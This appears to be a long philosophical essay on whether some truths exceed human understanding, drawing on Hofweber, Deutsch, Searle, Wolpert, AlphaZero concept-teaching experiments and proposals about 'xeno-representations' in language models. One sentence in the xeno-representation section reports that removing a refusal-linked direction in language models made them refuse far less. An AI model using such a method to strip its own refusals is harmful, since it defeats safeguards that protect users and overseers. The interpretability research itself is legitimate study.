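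Hofweber concludes that no alien could represent more facts than people can, although aliens could have better technology. His *Conceptual Idealism Without Ontological Idealism* separates what there is from what is the case, so this conclusion doesn't make the world itself depend on us. Dinosaurs, for example, existed before there were any people to think about them. In his view, the range of what could be true or false depends on human minds, but people don't decide which statements are true.

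A natural objection is that this shows something only about the word "everything", not about the world. Hofweber anticipates the objection and contrasts his view with that of someone who claims to own everything because they use "everything" to mean their own possessions. That person ignores things that belong to others. Hofweber says he isn't ignoring anything, because there is no larger collection of propositions of which our language can express only some.

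He also asks the question without mentioning facts: could an alien inscription have a meaning that no human sentence could have? He says it couldn't, because people can express the content of any inscription that has one.

The community without "because" shows why this answer is unsatisfying. Suppose its members had the phrase "every fact" and used it just as Hofweber says we do. Their claim "We can express every fact" would be true, because it would generalise only over their own sentences. Their claim that our sentences with "because" had no content would also be true, in their sense of "content". Yet they still could not say why the street was wet. So the same claims can be true when we make them, even if we too are missing something.

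Hofweber could answer that we can say what this community lacks only because we have the word "because", and that nobody could say in a human language what humans lack. This is correct, but it limits how we can describe our position and doesn't show that our position is better than theirs.

Hofweber's argument also depends on the disputed view that phrases like "that grass is green" do not name propositions. He calls the question largely empirical, since it concerns how people use such phrases. If the phrases do name propositions, as many philosophers think, his earlier reasons for expecting ineffable facts still stand.

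### An insight that is not a fact

Filcheva, who wrote her dissertation under Hofweber and Alan Nelson, agrees that there are no ineffable facts, but she doesn't think this leads to idealism. People who find the idea of a true contradiction incoherent don't conclude that human minds keep contradictions out of the world. Likewise, if the idea of an ineffable fact is incoherent, we don't need to suppose that minds shape the world to explain why there are none. On this view, the match between facts and human minds is not the coincidence Hofweber took it for.

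Nagel thought the possibility of ineffable facts showed how independent of us the world is. Filcheva replies that such facts would not show that the facts we *can* represent are independent of us. Kant, for example, believed in a reality beyond human knowledge but held that the world people experience depends on the mind.

These replies help only if the idea of an ineffable fact really is incoherent. One of Filcheva's arguments is that there is only one reality, so it must be possible to describe it in a single, unified way. If aliens could express truths that people couldn't, she argues, we could not make sense of the idea that they share one reality with us. This seems too strong, because a single reality could have a unified description that only some of its inhabitants could give. The people without "because", for example, could share one reality with us.

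Filcheva (2023), in *Can there be a feature‐placing language?*, also argues that a language without subjects and predicates is impossible. All its sentences would resemble "It is raining", where "it" doesn't name anything. She thinks such sentences would have too little internal structure to mean anything. If she is right, any alien language must have subjects and predicates, as ours do. But it could also have structures that human languages lack, just as English has "because" as well as subjects and predicates.

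Filcheva proposes that something about reality may be ineffable without being a fact. Her example is the question of why anything exists at all. If someone answers by naming a thing that brought everything else into existence, we can ask why that thing exists. Filcheva suggests that the answer might instead be a direct insight, which nobody could put into a statement that is true or false. People who had this insight would see that the world had to exist, and would no longer feel that anything needed explaining. She doesn't claim that anyone has reported having it, but argues that we should accept that it is possible, because human reason otherwise demands an explanation that no statement can give.

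It is hard to see how anyone could tell such an insight from a loss of interest in the question, since there would be no claim to check. Filcheva also thinks that people could in principle attain the insight, though they could not put it into words. Her general idea, that a mind can lack something other than a fact, may fit the bat's sonar better, since on Lewis's view people lack an ability there.

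### What people could say but not understand

Davidson gives good reason to set aside the idea of a language wholly alien to ours, because nobody could have grounds for believing they had found one. A partly translatable language is harder to rule out. Every human sentence might translate into it while some of its sentences translated into no human language, just as English can express everything the community without "because" can say, and more. Hofweber may be right that we shouldn't describe this as a shortage of facts, but the comparison between the two languages still makes sense. The idea of a difference in kind therefore still makes sense in this form, though these arguments don't show that such a language exists.

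The most secure claim is that people could state some truths in words they already have and yet never understand them. Davidson, Hofweber and Filcheva can all accept this, because their arguments are about what people can express or represent, and the child at the chessboard already has all the necessary words. But if the child can't understand the explanation only because it is too long, a better memory would help, and the limit is one of degree.

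## Whether a person with pencil and paper could follow any explanation

Pencil and paper give a person extra memory. The child at the chessboard could write down the possible moves and work through them one at a time, without holding them all in mind. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out any computation that a computer can. David Deutsch, who laid the foundations of quantum computing, argues that people could also understand anything that anyone could explain.

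### Following a program by hand

When Alan Turing described his imaginary computing machine in 1936, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and Turing was modelling what such people did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that he and Alonzo Church were each trying to define "effective method" precisely. An effective method has a finite number of exact instructions and produces its result in a finite number of steps. A person can follow it with only paper and pencil, without needing insight or ingenuity.

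Here is a short example. Write down two whole numbers greater than zero, then follow these instructions:

1. If the two numbers are equal, stop.
2. Otherwise, subtract the smaller number from the larger, and replace the larger with the result.
3. Go back to instruction 1.

Someone who starts with 21 and 15 does the following:

| Numbers on the paper | What the person does |
|---|---|
| 21 and 15 | Replaces 21 with 21 − 15 = 6 |
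| 6 and 15 | Replaces 15 with 15 − 6 = 9 |
| 6 and 9 | Replaces 9 with 9 − 6 = 3 |
| 6 and 3 | Replaces 6 with 6 − 3 = 3 |
| 3 and 3 | Stops |

The result, 3, is the largest number that divides both 21 and 15 exactly. The person doesn't need to know this, or even what division is.

The same person could work out a tax bill or choose a chess move by following a different list of instructions. Turing's universal machine can imitate any other machine by storing a description of it as a list of instructions and following them. *Quantized Columns* (Nielsen, 2015) calls a computer universal if the right program can make it perform "any algorithmic process whatsoever", given enough memory and time. Turing wrote in 1948 that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and a rubber "is in effect a universal machine".

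Even a universal machine cannot compute everything. If someone ignores the rule about zero and starts the program above with 5 and 0, it never stops, because 5 − 0 is 5. That case is easy to spot, but no program, whether carried out by a clerk, a phone or a supercomputer, can determine for every program and starting point whether the run will eventually stop.

### People as universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if human brains are only too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no computer could overcome the obstacle, he argued, then Rees is claiming that the world cannot be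 explained, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

Deutsch distinguishes this universality of explanation from the universality of computation. In the interview *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), he says that people don't understand explanatory universality because they haven't understood computational universality. Visitors from Alpha Centauri could have faster computers with more memory, he says, "but that's it". A laptop is already computationally universal in this sense, but that doesn't make it an explainer. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanatory knowledge, which people do by guessing explanations and criticising their guesses. He wrote then that programs to date "have no idea what they are doing or why".

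In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked why artificial minds would not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch's hardware argument was that the brain can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that people can use whatever technology makes another mind faster. His software argument addressed the possibility that extraterrestrials have a special brain part for concepts that humans lack. He replied that any such part must itself be a computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain, so a person could gain the same ability by receiving an artificial device that produced the same signals.

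Deutsch told Patel that an ape could probably run a human mind too, if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. On his view, apes mainly lack a program. Extra memory alone would not give them one, so by the resource test this is a difference of kind. Deutsch thinks there are no more such differences between us and any more advanced mind, because a mind that can create explanations at all can create any explanation.

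But his reply about brain parts makes it hard to draw the line there. If people can understand whatever they could understand after someone rebuilt their brains, then apes can understand quantum theory. To separate people from apes, Deutsch has to say that people can reach new concepts by learning, with the brains they have. His account of guessing and criticism is meant to show how they do this, and it explains well why people don't have a fixed stock of ideas. It doesn't show that guessing could lead them to every idea, since a process can produce new things forever and still miss some, just as a person counting 2, 4, 6 and so on never runs out of numbers but never reaches 7.

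### How many steps fit into a lifetime

A person who carried out one step every second for 80 years, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion steps. At that rate, a computation of a trillion steps would take about 32,000 years, or 400 such lifetimes. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish it in less than 17 minutes.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs. Two computers can both be universal and still differ enormously in what they get done. Also, no physical machine has the unlimited memory that the theory assumes.

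Deutsch accepts that speed and memory limit what anyone can do. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. For 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ routes. A computer checking a billion routes a second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe. Cleverer methods can handle 30 cities easily, but Deutsch says that many travelling salesman problems would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. If no shortcut exists for such a problem, an alien's computer couldn't solve it in that time either, so it wouldn't show that people are worse off than other minds.

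By the resource test, a shortfall of 32,000 years is a difference of degree, because more time would remove it. A computer would also remove it if the person only wants the answer, but it is less clear that it would help them understand why the answer is right.

Often the reason is much shorter than the calculation. Running the subtraction program on 7 and a 100-digit number would take far longer than the age of the universe, but one sentence explains why the program works: subtracting one number from the other doesn't change which numbers divide both, and the largest number that divides two equal numbers is that number itself. Anyone who understands this understands why every run of the program works, including runs too long for anyone to finish.

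The time limit therefore matters most for truths that have no short explanation. Some facts don't even have a short description. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, but fewer than 2⁹⁰ strings with under 90 digits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 100-digit strings can have a description under 90 digits long. Deutsch could answer that a string without a pattern has no explanation that people could fail to understand.

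A harder case for Deutsch would be a truth whose explanation a larger mind could take in all at once but a person could only read page by page. Paper stores information, but the reader still has to bring the right parts together. If seeing the point meant holding 50 items in mind at once, the person would need a larger working memory, however much paper they had. Deutsch expects technology to equalise memory as well as speed. Whether the difference is then one of degree depends on whether we count changing the brain as adding a shared resource, the same choice that arose with the cat's neurons.

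### Carrying out every step and understanding nothing

By definition, an effective method needs no insight from the person who follows it. Someone could spend 80 years following instructions to subtract 0 from 5 repeatedly, when understanding them would have led that person to stop after the first line.

Turing said that the problems his computer could solve were ones that clerks could solve "working to fixed rules, and without understanding". He also wrote a chess program for a person to follow on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* says that the person following it need not know that the symbols stand for chess moves. The entry also describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn they have translated a Portuguese sentence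 into Russian.

The best-known example of this kind is the Chinese room. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without knowing that they are answers or what the stories are about. Searle concluded that a computer cannot understand a language just by running a program, because the computer has nothing that he didn't have in the room.

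Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. Some philosophers then suggested that running the program might create a second mind, separate from his. For example, if someone asked in Chinese, "What did you eat for breakfast?", the answer would not describe Searle's breakfast.

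Searle used his example to argue against the idea that computers could understand, but it also bears on what people can understand. Suppose aliens sent us a program that reproduced the mind of one of their physicists, and someone ran it by hand over many thousands of years. If Searle is right, running the program would not produce any understanding of alien physics. Even if his critics are right and it produced an alien physicist who understood the subject, the person with the pencil could still understand none of it.

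The person with the alien program shows that someone can be able to emulate a mind without being able to think its thoughts. This is a problem for an argument Deutsch made in 2019. He was answering the worry that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) might think so much better than people that people would be like insects to them. He wrote that since any universal computer can emulate any other, "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory.

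Deutsch could reply that a brain running its own program is not like Searle in the room. A person can understand English even though none of their neurons does. If the alien's way of thinking became part of how someone thought, rather than a list of rules they obeyed, they would understand the physics. Something like this happens when a child who has learned long division by rote later sees why it works. But it doesn't follow that people could do the same with every set of rules, as explanatory universality claims, and computational universality gives no reason to believe they could.

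Deutsch notes that Searle has doubted that the brain is a computer at all. Deutsch replies that universality is a fact about physics, and that a universal computer can imitate any physical object, including a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this claim differs from Turing's, which was about people calculating by fixed rules, and that nobody knows whether a universal Turing machine can simulate every physical system. Deutsch says only that the best current physics supports his view and that this physics could be wrong.

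### Whether every adult could learn quantum computing

Patel asked about people much less skilled than Deutsch. In an American literacy survey, 21–24% of adults were in the lowest group, who could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel suggested that if these adults could never explain quantum computing, then people are not universal explainers.

Deutsch accepted that some people have brain damage too severe for such tasks. But if the problem affected 24% of the population, he said, it was "definitely not hardware". He compared these adults to his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, and they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. When Patel asked whether the adults in the lowest group could learn about quantum computing in a different culture, Deutsch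 said yes, though they might first have to learn much more than physics, such as the habit of thinking in terms of logic rather than pride or fear.

Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that the differences between people are largely in their brains. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere and researchers may have missed the real cause, such as parents unconsciously responding to some trait that the twins share.

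The twin studies don't settle the question. An IQ score measures what someone can do in a short time after a particular upbringing, so even a strongly inherited score would not show that the person could never learn something. But Deutsch doesn't give good evidence for his own answer. A condition can be common and still be physical, as short-sightedness is. And if we can always say that people who fail to learn something didn't want it enough, no failure could count against his claim. It would be more informative to teach willing adults for years and see whether some stopped making progress despite their efforts.

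Whatever the result, it would be weak evidence about the limits of the species. Quantum computing would be within human reach even if only one person in a million could understand it, and even if everyone could, there might still be other things that nobody could understand.

Patel also asked what could show that some interesting problems have no solution. Deutsch said that no experiment could refute his view, but that claims of insolubility are bad explanations because people could make them about anything. Someone could just as easily claim that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier. He accepts limits when there is an argument for them, as there is for mathematical statements that nobody can prove or disprove. Even these limits need not make physics incomprehensible. If a law of nature contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it down and study its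 properties.

This is a reasonable demand to make of someone like McGinn, who says that a particular problem is beyond us. It works less well against Rees, whose view is more scientific than Deutsch's, according to Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* Rees suggests only that some explanations might be beyond us. His suggestion therefore doesn't compete with any explanation, unlike a myth that blames winter on a goddess, which competes with astronomy's explanation of the seasons.

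### Mathematics made of finite strings

Wolpert offers the kind of argument Deutsch asks for. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, he observes that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite set. "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols, and a proof is a finite list of such strings. Physicists write their theories in mathematics, so physics has the same form, as does ordinary language.

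Some writers consider it wonderful luck that human language can express logic and the laws of nature. Wolpert is suspicious of this luck, since people developed language for purposes such as talking around a campfire after a hunt. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might feel just as lucky. Perhaps mathematics seems to describe reality so well because people notice only the small part of reality that it can describe.

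He also gives a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and none had the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully. By a rule that goes back to Laplace, if all *n* cases so far share a feature, the chance that the next one has it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With a billion species, the chance that humans are an exception is about one in a billion. But the same calculation would show that humans almost certainly cannot do algebra, since no other species can. The rule applies only when we know nothing relevant about the next case, and we know a lot about humans.

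The argument about strings is more interesting, but Deutsch has a good reply to the comparison with ants. A person who writes and follows strings of symbols can carry out any computation that a computer can, and nobody has shown that ants can do this with scent trails. Church and Turing also started from very different definitions of calculation and arrived at the same set of functions, which suggests that they had found a natural boundary rather than an accident of notation. Wolpert could answer that both were humans writing finite strings. He says something similar about category theory, which shows that almost all branches of mathematics are versions of one simple structure. He suggests that this simplicity may be a feature of mathematicians rather than of mathematics.

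Wolpert asks what mathematics would be like without this restriction. A proof might have infinitely many steps, which might even form a continuous line, with one step for every real number, instead of a list numbered 1, 2, 3. Logicians already study infinitely long sentences, but they do so in papers of finite length. Wolpert thinks such papers only point to a larger mathematics that people cannot take in directly.

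Pointing may be enough for representational access, though, as it is with the tesseract. Wolpert would need a truth about infinite proofs that no finite text could convey, and he couldn't write one down if it existed. But simulation doesn't fully answer him, because even if finite strings can simulate every physical system, including an alien working through an infinite proof, the person running the simulation might not understand the proof.

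Wolpert says people almost surely have limits in the kinds of thinking they can do. But he leaves open whether understanding reality requires ideas, as basic as the idea of a question, that people could never imagine. He thinks people can never rule this out and, in practice, can never confirm it by reasoning. His own essay is a finite string of symbols, so if he is right, it may leave out something that would overturn its argument. He compares this to Gödel's proof that no sufficiently powerful system of mathematics can prove itself free of contradictions. Mathematicians still trust their theorems, and Wolpert thinks the mere possibility of a hidden flaw is no reason to reject his argument.

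### Asking another mind

Wolpert suggests several ways people might get around the limit. One is to build a computer that can do what no Turing machine can, such as telling whether any given program will stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposed design that would use the way gravity slows time, and whose inventors say it doesn't conflict with accepted physics. A person could use such a machine to learn whether a program would ever stop, but the machine might not explain why.

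People could also connect new devices to their brains. Wolpert is unsure how much this would help, because he suspects tools may have enlarged the abilities people already had without adding new kinds of ability. Boudry and colleagues are more optimistic about tools.

His other suggestions all involve asking someone else. People might learn to communicate with whales or extraterrestrials. They might design descendants with better minds, or build artificial intelligences that surpass them. He expects some of these successors within 50 to 100 years, and imagines people asking them whether there are things humans cannot conceive of.

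He thinks artificial intelligences may soon be beyond human understanding because they will make binding agreements with one another, written as programs. Such a program can carry out any computation, so no general method can predict what a network of them will do. But the artificial intelligences would have no such method either, unless they could compute more than a universal computer can. People can also understand a function without being able to compute its values, as Deutsch said of *f*(*x*).

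If a successor answered "yes" to Wolpert's question, people would understand the answer, just as Nagel's nine-year-olds could understand that there are truths they will never conceive. People could decide whether to believe the successor by checking how often it had been right about things they could test. If they did believe it, they would know that inconceivable ideas exist, which Wolpert thinks they cannot establish by their own reasoning.

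## Chess concepts taught by AlphaZero and model concepts without human names

Chess programs have played better than people since the 1990s, so researchers can already test whether another kind of mind has ideas that people lack, without waiting for Wolpert's successors. They can search for such ideas inside a program and then try to teach them to people.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. AlphaZero might play better than people because it checks more moves, because it reasons in new ways with ideas people already have, or because it has ideas people lack. Checking more moves would be a difference of degree, so the researchers looked for the other two.

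*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) gave reason to expect a lot of overlap between AlphaZero's chess and human chess. It reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the program's internal activity, although nobody had taught it any.

### Finding a concept as a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, defined by a weight for each neuron. Multiplying each neuron's number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept.

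To find directions without using human labels, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines from its search. They looked for weights that would give the chosen line a higher score after every move. Here is an invented example with three neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen line, after one move | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Worse line, after one move | 6 | 2 | 1 |
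| Chosen line, after two moves | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Worse line, after two moves | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Weights of 0, 0 and 1 work, because the chosen line then scores 5 against 1 after the first move and 6 against 2 after the second. Putting all the weight on neuron 1 fails after the first move, and putting it all on neuron 2 fails after both. One layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 neurons, so many directions could fit. They favoured directions that give most neurons a weight of zero. They also looked for concepts that a good plan avoids, by requiring the chosen line to have the lower score.

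### Two filters and what they removed

Schut and colleagues filtered the directions they found because many were useless, applying to only one position, and others matched ideas people already had.

The researchers first tested whether another program could learn each concept. For each direction, they collected "prototypes", positions in which AlphaZero's plan depends on the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version about the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on others. In the examples they report, the student improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the prototypes had something in common that a network could learn. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

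The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the network's activity on each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the more accurate reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

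"Novel" here means only that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, so a human player might have had the idea without using it in those games. In the 16,384-neuron layer, AlphaZero's games produced activity in only about 5% more independent directions than the human games did (8,269 versus 7,857).

The teaching filter matters more for the question of human limits. The study discarded hard-to-teach concepts before any person saw them, so it probably missed any AlphaZero concepts that nobody can learn. Its success in teaching people therefore can't show that such concepts don't exist. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), acknowledged that AI systems' knowledge "may be hard to understand or learn from".

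Many of the rejected directions may have been noise or ideas that the student already had, so the 97.6% rejection rate does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. The student was itself a version of AlphaZero, so a concept that it learned easily might still be hard for a person, whose brain represents chess positions differently.

### Four grandmasters before and after study

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each got a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in all, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first tried to find the best move in each puzzle, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or gave them a name for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it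 matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if the 13 concepts are the sample, it should be at least 0.3 based on their own counts. The gain is probably not just luck, but it is less certain than they suggest. Four puzzles and limited study time are not enough to show that a grandmaster could never learn the five concepts without a gain.

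The grandmasters had no control group. Schut and colleagues compared concept training with training on random positions only for the student program. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then tried the same final puzzles. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since even a world champion could notice after 12 solutions that the natural move in these puzzles tends to be wrong.

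One of the puzzles shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke one of Black's pawns into advancing, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In the line that follows, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade. White stands better here because the pawn's advance has left Black's king vulnerable, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

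Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination was new and went against their usual principles. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four puzzles. A grandmaster commenting on another puzzle for the same concept explained the purpose of AlphaZero's moves but called part of the plan "not natural".

So the grandmasters could follow the reasons for particular moves, but it is less clear that they grasped the concept meant to connect the puzzles. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common, and warn that their description of the concept may be incomplete. The grandmasters may have learned to recognise the concept without being able to describe it, or they may have understood each plan separately. Higher scores fit both explanations. It would help to include similar-looking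 puzzles where the concept doesn't apply, because someone who had only learned to prefer surprising moves would get those wrong.

If the gains reflect learning, a little study narrowed the gap between AlphaZero and the grandmasters on these concepts, so the gap is one of degree.

### Ideas that people are unlikely to have

Some ideas may take little study to understand and still never occur to anyone. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) look for "alien" research ideas, which make sense given the existing literature but which no current group of researchers is well placed to propose.

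They began with 16,068 papers on large language models, the AI systems that produce text. From these they extracted 273 "idea atoms", recurring methods such as using formal grammars to generate test problems. They then trained one small model to estimate how plausible it was that a set of atoms would appear together in a paper, and another to estimate how close the set was to existing authors' past work. They scored all 3,353,896 possible combinations of three atoms to find plausible ones far from anyone's past work. A language model turned the best 300 into written proposals.

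Language models tend to drift out of character when people ask them to play a role. One proposal is to turn the character's traits and memories into settings that an algorithm tunes, instead of relying on written instructions. Whether or not this works, someone who knows the field can understand the idea straight away.

To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025 and checked its 10,000 highest-ranked combinations against the 2,424 that appeared in 2025 papers. Ranking by plausibility alone found 762 of the 2,424, when chance would have found about 21. Only 29 of the 762 combined atoms that had never appeared together before. Ranking with a moderate preference for unlikely ideas found 453 combinations, including 40 that were new in this sense, while ranking with a very strong preference found none.

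We would expect to find none if researchers don't think of such ideas, but also if the ideas are bad. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave the alien ideas an average quality score of 4.03, the same as ideas whose atoms the language model Claude had chosen. But random combinations still scored 3.75, and Claude had written up the proposals for every method, so the ratings may reflect the writing as much as the choice of atoms.

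The ideas that Artiles and colleagues' system produces are unlikely to occur to researchers, but they are not unthinkable. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that the system can only recombine concepts already in the literature, so a larger or more varied group of researchers could presumably reach the same ideas. These ideas resemble the questions that McGinn thinks people cannot ask, except that people can ask these as soon as someone suggests them.

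### Locating a representation without interpreting it

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes the stronger possibility that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and calls these xeno-representations. A new combination of familiar concepts doesn't qualify. For example, anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand what a mermaid is.

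They call a distinction a xeno-representation if a model represents and uses it but people can't adequately relate it to their own concepts. They don't claim to have found any, and their examples are hypothetical. But they argue that researchers would probably have missed any that exist, because most methods start from a human concept, such as truth or sentiment, and look for something in the model that matches it.

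There is some evidence that chess networks form representations less familiar to humans. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a grandmaster-level network with 270 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper layers, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". This drop doesn't show what the deeper layers represent, because the human concepts might still be there in a form that is harder to detect, or the network might no longer need them by that stage.

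Pierucci and colleagues therefore separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have found a direction in language models that is connected with refusing requests. Removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. The researchers know where this representation is and roughly what it means. If they located a xeno-representation, they would know what it did but not what it meant.

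Pierucci and colleagues sketch a search with three requirements. First, researchers must be able to find the same structure repeatedly across different prompts and datasets. Second, changing the structure must have a specific, repeatable effect on the model's behavior, beyond that of an equally large random change. Researchers should choose the structure and the expected effect using one dataset and test them on another, because anyone who searches through enough structures will find striking coincidences. Third, attempts to say what the structure means must give weak or conflicting answers even though the structure is stable.

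For example, a feature might activate on a deceptive promise, music that avoids its expected final chord, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call all of these overturned expectations. If the feature consistently failed to activate on other overturned expectations, the model might be using a finer distinction that people have never made.

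The last requirement is the weakest. Attempts to interpret a structure might fail because no human concept fits, but also because the method is poor or nobody has thought of the right concept yet. Schut and colleagues could locate AlphaZero's concepts and use them to train another program, but had trouble saying exactly what they were. By these standards, the concepts would have looked like good candidates for xeno-representations, yet the grandmasters seem to have learned some of them from a few examples.

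This suggests a further test, in which researchers show people many cases where the feature is active and many where it isn't, then see whether they can learn to sort new ones. If they can, they have acquired the concept, even if it has no name yet. Pierucci and colleagues hope that researchers can progress from locating such structures to translating and eventually understanding them. A xeno-representation, as they define it, is therefore beyond the concepts people have now, but people may still be able to acquire it.

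If people never learned to sort the cases, they could still use an instrument to do it. They might know everything that activates the feature and everything it affects, and still feel that they don't know what it means. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Nagel's bat. Lewis's reply to Nagel would apply here too, because people might lack an ability rather than a fact.

### More properties than descriptions

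Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a model's internal states have more properties than anyone could describe. A state is the list of numbers that a set of neurons produces at one moment. Mathematically, a property is the set of states that have it.

A description is a finite string of symbols, as Wolpert observed of everything in human mathematics. Such strings can be numbered, like the sentences in Hofweber's argument about real numbers, so the properties that people can describe fit into a list, D1, D2, D3 and so on. If neurons can take any value in a continuous range, there are infinitely many states, and we can pick out an endless series of them, s1, s2, s3 and so on. Cantor's method then produces a property that isn't on the list. The table shows how it might begin:

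| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | **yes** | no | yes | yes |
| D2 | no | **no** | yes | no |
| D3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| D4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| New property | no | yes | no | yes |

The new property reverses each answer on the diagonal, so it differs from D1 about s1, from D2 about s2, and so on for every property on the list. If we added it to the list, the same method would produce another property that isn't on the list.

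The argument is valid, but it is about what one language can describe and doesn't identify a property that every language must miss. As with Hofweber's real numbers, a helpful being could introduce a word for any particular property. The argument is also about descriptions, and people have concepts they can't put into words. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it.

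A more serious problem is that the argument applies equally to the model. Almost all these properties are arbitrary collections of states, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of them play no part in what a model does. A trained model is a finite list of numbers and a finite program that uses them, so any distinction it uses can be finitely described by giving the numbers, the program and instructions for reading off the distinction. The model can no more use a property with no finite description than people can, so the argument cannot establish that even one xeno-representation exists. Pierucci and colleagues agree that only experiments can settle whether any do.

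Real computers also store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has only finitely many states. A model with *N* states has 2^*N* properties. Ten neurons that can only be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ properties. Anyone could specify any one of these properties by writing "yes" or "no" for each of the 1,024 states, which would take a page or two. With 100 such neurons there are about 10³⁰ states, and nobody could write out such a list. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that for real models the gap is one of length and complexity.

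But no model could store such a list either. The chess network that Lomasov and colleagues studied has 270 million parameters, which would fill 90,000 pages at 3,000 to a page. Any distinction the network uses can be described in roughly that many pages or fewer. A person could read such a description in principle but could never take it all in, so by Hofweber's definition the limit would be one of practice. Counting parameters cannot show whether a much shorter description exists, or whether people could learn the distinction from examples without one.

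## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and human understanding

Since November 2026, mathematicians have had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that would fill about 340,000 pages at 50 lines to a page. Computers have checked every step, but no person has read the whole proof. Few people would want to read 90,000 pages of a chess network's parameters, but mathematicians badly want to read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. We can therefore ask whether people fail to understand a real argument because it is too long or because it uses ideas they lack.

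### What the hypothesis says about prime numbers

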